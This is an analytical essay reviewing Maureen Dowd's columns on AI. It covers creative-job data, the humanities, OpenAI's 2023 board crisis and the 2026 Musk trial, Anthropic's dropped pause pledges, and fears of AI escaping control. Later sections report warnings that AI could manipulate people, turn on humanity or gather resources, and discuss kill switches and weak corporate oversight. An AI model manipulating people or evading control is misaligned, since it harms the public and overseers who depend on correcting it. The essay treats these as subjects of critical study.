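Mike Schur, the creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the writers' bargaining committee, had thought the studios might tell writers "we don't need you" before 2026. Instead, the studios signed a contract that runs until May 2030. But the contract only sets terms for the work that exists, and there is now much less of it.

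In *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, Wilkins (2026) cites the data journalist Joseph Politano's count of more than 200,000 American creative jobs lost in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. Politano found comparable losses only during the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The figures show only that the losses followed ChatGPT's release, not that AI caused them, as the headline claims. Axios (2026) counted 370,000 jobs lost since 2022 in the wider information sector, about a third of them in film and sound recording. It pointed to the end of the streaming boom, mergers and production leaving the country. Dowd had already written that streaming had "hit a ceiling."

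Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) tests whether AI caused job losses in California, where film, television and sound employment fell by 29.6 percent between late 2022 and 2025. If AI were the main cause, the occupations whose tasks it can do best should have lost the most jobs. But writers and artists, who are more exposed to AI, gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them. About half of the state's 114,000 lost creative jobs reflected conditions particular to California, such as its high costs. This is good evidence that AI was not the main cause. The report's statement that AI "is not responsible" goes a little too far, since figures for such broad occupations could hide a smaller effect.

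Earnings have held up too. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* summarizes a comparison of artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that language models could do or help with. Composers and music directors score about 0.70, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. Through 2024, earnings in the more exposed occupations showed no clear fall relative to the others, although some had weaker job growth in 2023. The scores cover only language models, so they are a poor guide to the threat from something like Tilly Norwood, which depends on generated video.

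The clearest harm is among freelancers who find work online. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reviews several studies of online freelance markets. One found that image generators had reduced artists' employment and earnings, including those of highly skilled artists. Another found sharp falls in demand for writing and translation, especially for short jobs. Online freelancers have no union contract and often sell a single task, which a client can easily give to a chatbot. The translators in Dowd's 2014 column have turned out to be a better example of workers harmed by AI than the screenwriters in her 2023 column.

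Hollywood is using more AI. Otis College cites federal survey data in which 43 percent of American film and sound companies reported using it, though several studios told its researchers they mainly used it for office work such as billing. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026) cites a *Los Angeles Times* finding that nearly 30 of 250 open jobs at the major studios in late June 2026 involved AI. Some writers and editors who can't find work in the industry are now training AI models, according to *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (Priyadarshini, 2026). They are being paid to teach the machines, as Lanier wanted, but the pay is unstable and they took the work because their usual jobs had disappeared.

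### The humanities again, May 2026

Dowd returned to her Columbia subject, the humanities, in *What A.I. Kant Do* (May 2026). "Humans may be on the way out," it begins. "But at least the humanities are back." This time technology executives are praising them. Daniela Amodei, a literature major who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, told ABC News that studying the humanities would be "more important than ever," partly because AI models are already good at science and mathematics. Reed Hastings, a Netflix founder, told Dowd that AI is better at rational thinking than at emotional depth, and that its last job will be "stand-up comedian."

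Lichtenberg appears again, now lecturing at Johns Hopkins and surprised that students were eager to read Kant, Nietzsche and Camus. Three years earlier, he had been content to leave such reading to the weirdos.

Rob Reich, who teaches the ethics of technology at Stanford, told Dowd that computer science enrollment there had fallen in the past 18 months, the first decline in 20 years. His figure covers only one university, and students who leave computer science may choose economics or biology over English. Dowd's related claim that technology jobs "may be drying up" holds mainly for beginners. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and cites research showing a notable decline in employment among young software developers since 2022. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautions that such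 patterns can't establish how much of the change AI caused. In California's creative economy, software developers of all ages gained jobs over roughly the same period, according to Otis College.

Some of Dowd's academic friends doubt that there is a revival. They see humanities departments closing, graduate programs shrinking and reading scores falling. Dowd also cites a *Washington Post* report on a Texas study that ranked liberal arts last among undergraduate programs for how well they paid off after college. The study covers people who have already graduated, so employers could still want more literature majors in the future. But Amodei and Hastings offer only their opinions as evidence that this will happen, and students choosing a degree have good reason to give more weight to what graduates earn. Dowd shares some of the doubt, suggesting that the tech executives may be "feeling guilty"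 and thinking wishfully.

The executives' argument is also easier to undermine than the one Wieseltier gave Dowd in 2023. They value the humanities for abilities that AI lacks, so their argument weakens each time AI acquires one of them, and Dowd herself adds "yet" when she lists what AI can't do. Wieseltier's argument would still hold even if AI wrote better plays than people, because someone would have to decide what AI should be allowed to do.

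## Whether the people who run AI companies can be trusted

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Investors objected, employees threatened to leave with him, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. Dowd's column about this, *Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse*, opens by comparing "the story of OpenAI" to her favorite episode of *The Twilight Zone*. In the episode, aliens give world leaders a book called *To Serve Man*. The title reassures everyone, and the codebreakers realize too late that the book is a cookbook.

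In 2016 Dowd interviewed Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman at OpenAI's makeshift office in San Francisco. They presented themselves as a "Praetorian guard" against runaway AI and against lords of the cloud who dreamed of creating a new species. "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves," Sutskever told her. Brockman said it was not enough to build the technology and "toss it over the fence." Dowd now writes that OpenAI is "tossing a lot of alarming stuff over the fence," and that Altman has gone from humanity's watchdog to a man "less interested in peril than investors."

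Sutskever's remark looks worst in hindsight, because he testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But that doesn't show he was lying in 2016. The cookbook comparison fails here because the aliens meant to eat people from the start, whereas OpenAI's founders became convinced by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Dowd's evidence better fits founders who changed their plans than founders who hid them. That is more worrying in one way, because a founder who is sincere today could give in to the same pressures.

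"Sugarcoating" fairly describes how Altman's tone changed. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shortly before the board fired him, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "we're heading towards the best world ever."

Dowd also has a better source on the danger than Musk and Wozniak, whom she relied on in January. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told *60 Minutes* that AI might turn on people and manipulate them with what it had learned from books, including Machiavelli's. A chatbot needs only words to manipulate people, so Hinton's point answers the *New Republic* writer who thought a menacing chatbot could do "nothing" to anyone. In this warning, Hinton explains how an AI system might gain power over people, but not why it would try to.

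### Altman's case for gradual release

Dowd quotes only one word from Altman, "jerk," his description of Musk. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman had argued for releasing AI. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

Altman argued that AGI's possible benefits were so great that society could not, and should not, stop its development forever. He thought a gradual arrival would be safer than a sudden one, because people and governments could try each system, see what went wrong and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. He also argued that a company can't foresee in a laboratory everything people will do with its product, so it has to release a system and learn from the mistakes to improve the next one. He accepted that the risks of release might one day outweigh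 the benefits, and said OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

Dowd's January column is an example of what he hoped for. With no technical training, she tried a weak chatbot and warned a large audience about stronger ones. But the argument assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to fix, and people might not get a second attempt with a system able to overpower them. Releasing a product also pushes rivals to hurry. After ChatGPT appeared, Google "scurried" to release its own chatbot, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a report from Dowd's own newspaper. When companies hurry, everyone else has less of the time to adapt that gradual release was meant to provide.

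### Why the board fired Altman

"We still don't know exactly what happened," Dowd wrote. She suggested that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role at the company, or that some advance in AI had startled the directors into acting.

The evidence is against the theory that the board fired Altman over a frightening advance. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, denied it and blamed years of dishonesty on his part, according to Fortune (2024). A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the firing followed a "loss of trust" between Altman and the board and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found, according to the summary, that the board had acted within its powers but that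 Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

Dowd's guess about Sutskever is more plausible. Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as a director, wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of undermining his executives, and cited his own treatment as one example. But he testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a recent slight can't be the whole explanation.

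Other witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described Altman in similar terms. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, complained in her testimony of his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

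These accusers are less independent of one another than they seem. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he admitted in a deposition that he had not checked several of her stories with the people involved. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." But Toner and Murati were describing their own dealings with Altman, so the charge of dishonesty doesn't depend on the memo.

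OpenAI's summary also separates trust from safety too neatly. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. That may have been less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI expected little from the release and had offered the underlying model to programmers since March 2022.

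In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reported a more troubling case in an investigation that Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Microsoft had launched an early form of ChatGPT in India without finishing a mandatory safety review, and Altman didn't mention this during many hours of briefing the board. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what they are told about safety reviews, even if no particular product has alarmed them. The magazine also found that many current and former employees were shocked by how little of WilmerHale's review OpenAI had disclosed. WilmerHale's full findings remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's summary against them.

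### Musk's good faith

Dowd is much kinder to Musk than to Altman. She mentions Musk's "manic edge" and offensive tweets, but writes that he "has been passionate in working against rogue A.I." and has lost sleep and friends over it.

Her main example is the quarrel in which Larry Page called Musk a "specist." She says Page broke with Musk for luring Sutskever from Google to OpenAI, and Musk later told the court the same thing, according to The Decoder. Metz and colleagues put the break earlier, before OpenAI existed. They describe an argument beside a fire pit at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing for resources and the best one winning. Musk said that machines would then destroy humanity. Whichever account is right, there is decent evidence that Musk's fear was real, because he was arguing with a close friend at a party and had no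 AI company of his own to promote.

It is not evidence that Musk would be safe to put in charge. Metz and colleagues also reported that in late 2017 he planned to take control of OpenAI, make it a commercial operation and join it to Tesla. He quit when the others resisted. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman was the defendant and had a strong reason to make Musk look bad. Sutskever had less reason to help Altman, whom he had tried to remove, and he testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me."

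Dowd also repeats a tweet in which Musk says he donated $100 million to OpenAI. The figure given at the trial was $38 million, out of a pledge of $1 billion. According to Ruwitch (2026), Musk told the court that his money and "other intangibles," including his reputation, were worth more than $100 million in total.

The column doesn't mention xAI, the for-profit AI company Musk had started earlier in 2023. His lawyers presented him in court as the defender of OpenAI's charitable mission, so OpenAI's side asked why xAI was not a charity. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes his reply, "For-profit companies can be socially beneficial," an argument Altman could also have made. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk also admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" are, although xAI issues them. When his lawyer wanted an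 expert to testify about human extinction, the judge limited the testimony and called Musk's position "ironic," according to *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. The jury took less than two hours to decide he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict doesn't vindicate Altman on the question that interested Dowd. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, though the judge suggested this would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

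Musk was probably afraid of AI, and he also wanted to own it. Dowd treated his fear as a reason to trust him, but someone convinced that AI could end the world may be less willing to let anyone else control it.

### Whether a company would stop itself

*Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and morals instead of how to regulate their companies. Dowd ends her column by asking whether we want "someone with a sunny disposition about A.I." in Altman's position, and she answers no. Aronoff's argument applies well here, because a gloomier chief executive would have the same investors and competitors. But character still matters, because regulators depend on companies to tell the truth about what they have built. At the trial, Musk's lawyer challenged Altman for telling a Senate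 committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without disclosing an indirect interest, according to The Mendocino Voice.

Dowd's phrase "kill switch" covers both a way to shut down a dangerous AI system and the will to use it. She writes that OpenAI's founders had promised kill switches, and that nobody in Silicon Valley "has any clue how to control" AI. The second claim was too strong for the AI of 2023, since OpenAI could turn off the computers that ran ChatGPT. But it was close to OpenAI's own position on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The company had acknowledged in July 2023 that it had no solution for controlling such a system.

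OpenAI showed less sign of having the will. When it made that admission, it promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told *The New Yorker* that the team got between one and two percent. OpenAI dissolved the team the year after making the promise.

The board was the nearest thing OpenAI had to a kill switch, because its directors could overrule the chief executive without asking investors. Sutskever said in his deposition that after the directors fired Altman, executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, and he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company. The directors had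 not been trying to stop a dangerous product, but if they could not keep Altman from returning, they would probably have struggled to withdraw a product that brought in billions of dollars.

Anthropic should have been the best counterexample. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it had become too commercial, and they promised to pause development if their safety measures fell behind their models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision that autumn in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company," according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But that argument also supports Dowd's point that the public can't count on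 companies to stop by themselves.

Four months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Dowd had called lawmakers and bureaucrats "snaillike," but in this case officials acted without waiting for a new law. However, Anthropic obeyed the order, and its models played no part in that decision. The episode shows that a government can overrule an AI company, which is much easier than shutting down an AI system that resists.

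### Dowd's change of mind about Musk

In January 2025, Dowd described Musk, Altman and other tech leaders as courtiers competing for President Trump's attention. She wrote in *Fast Times at West Wing High* that they wanted to "reprogram the government's regulatory engine." By then Musk had an office in the West Wing.

In her column from the autumn of 2025, Dowd no longer defends Musk. The column begins with her trying the "companions" in Grok, xAI's chatbot. One is Ani, an anime character in a corset who flirts with users and wears less the longer they talk to her. Dowd writes that Musk may think of himself as a "specist" on humanity's side, but his chatbots will draw lonely young men further away from other people. She now puts him with Altman among those "racing ahead." Both had once worried about AI without a kill switch, and in Yudkowsky's view they now want to be "the God Emperor of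 the Earth." She reached this conclusion almost two years after defending Musk, though the public knew about xAI and his 2017 attempt to control OpenAI by the end of 2023.

The column also explains better why AI might be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told Dowd that AI systems "don't need human emotions to steer toward targets" and were already doing things nobody wanted. "AI will turn on us, inadvertently or nonchalantly," she concludes. Unlike a rebellious teenager, an indifferent machine needs no grudge and could kill people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. In January 2023 Dowd gave no reason why a more skillful system would be disobedient, and here she at least gives one. She could have found it on Altman's blog, where he wrote in 2015 that an AI system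 which "simply doesn't care about us much either way" might wipe people out.

Her most concrete example is weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI model that posted requests for donations on X and soon had more than $51 million in cryptocurrency. But a person had connected it to X, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others had already given it money. People may well be willing to give resources to an AI system, but this example doesn't show that one could take them. Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties to halt the race, enforced by air strikes on data centers if necessary. Dowd thinks the chance of stopping it is "far-fetched."

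### Disobedient machines and obedient ones

Dowd fears that machines will escape human control and that their owners or rulers will misuse them. In its April 2026 policy recommendations, OpenAI mentioned both AI systems evading human control and governments using AI to undermine democracy, according to Ars Technica (2026). Dowd often moves from one fear to the other within a paragraph, but the two need different evidence.

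Her mid-February 2026 column on people leaving AI companies is mostly about the second. She writes that when she reported in Silicon Valley in 2017, the debate was whether AI would go to "the dark side." She says the executives have since gone there themselves, and calls them "the biggest sellouts of all time." She notes that Brockman, who had spoken highly of responsibility in 2016, gave $25 million to Trump's cause in 2025.

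Of the people who left, only Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a warning broad enough to include runaway AI, and he listed it with bioweapons and other crises. Zoë Hitzig quit OpenAI because she feared its technology would manipulate some people and benefit only those who could pay. Ryan Beiermeister lost her job there after objecting to plans for erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. The departures are a reason to worry about how these companies treat internal critics, but they are little evidence that AI will escape human control.

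*Real Despots Hijack Artificial Intelligence* (28 February 2026) again compares AI to a growing child. Dowd writes that AI is "a teenager now," "rebelling against authority," and that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, is too. Hegseth was fighting with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was the only one operating on classified military systems. According to Truthdig's *Pete Hegseth Wants the Keys to the AI Doomsday Machine*, they disagreed over whether Hegseth could use AI however he wanted or Anthropic could rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons without human oversight.

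The rebellious teenager is a poor image for this quarrel. Dowd quotes Amodei's warning that AI might let a government list everyone who disagrees with it and find "pockets of disloyalty" before they grow. That would require a machine that does exactly what officials tell it to. Better alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, should reduce the danger of the system escaping control. But it would not stop a ruler who had an obedient system, and might make him more effective.

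Amodei's refusal is also the best evidence in these columns against Dowd's line about sellouts. Krugman writes in *The Plot Against Intelligence, Human and Artificial* that Hegseth banned the use of Claude at a department that had relied on it heavily. Anthropic therefore lost an important customer. Dowd makes an exception for Amodei, calling him the "most responsible tech executive" in acknowledging AI's power. But she had once made an exception for Musk too, and Anthropic gave up its pause commitments the same month she praised its chief executive.

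The remedies for the two fears can conflict. Musk told Dowd in 2017 that humanity's fate depended on keeping the algorithms from being concealed and concentrated among technology and government elites. That idea was behind his line about Marcus Aurelius and Caligula. If companies published their models, no one could keep them to himself, but nobody could recall them the way the Commerce Department recalled Anthropic's. A kill switch, by contrast, gives whoever holds it power over everyone who depends on the system. In her 2023 columns, Dowd asks for a kill switch but doesn't name anyone she would trust to hold it.
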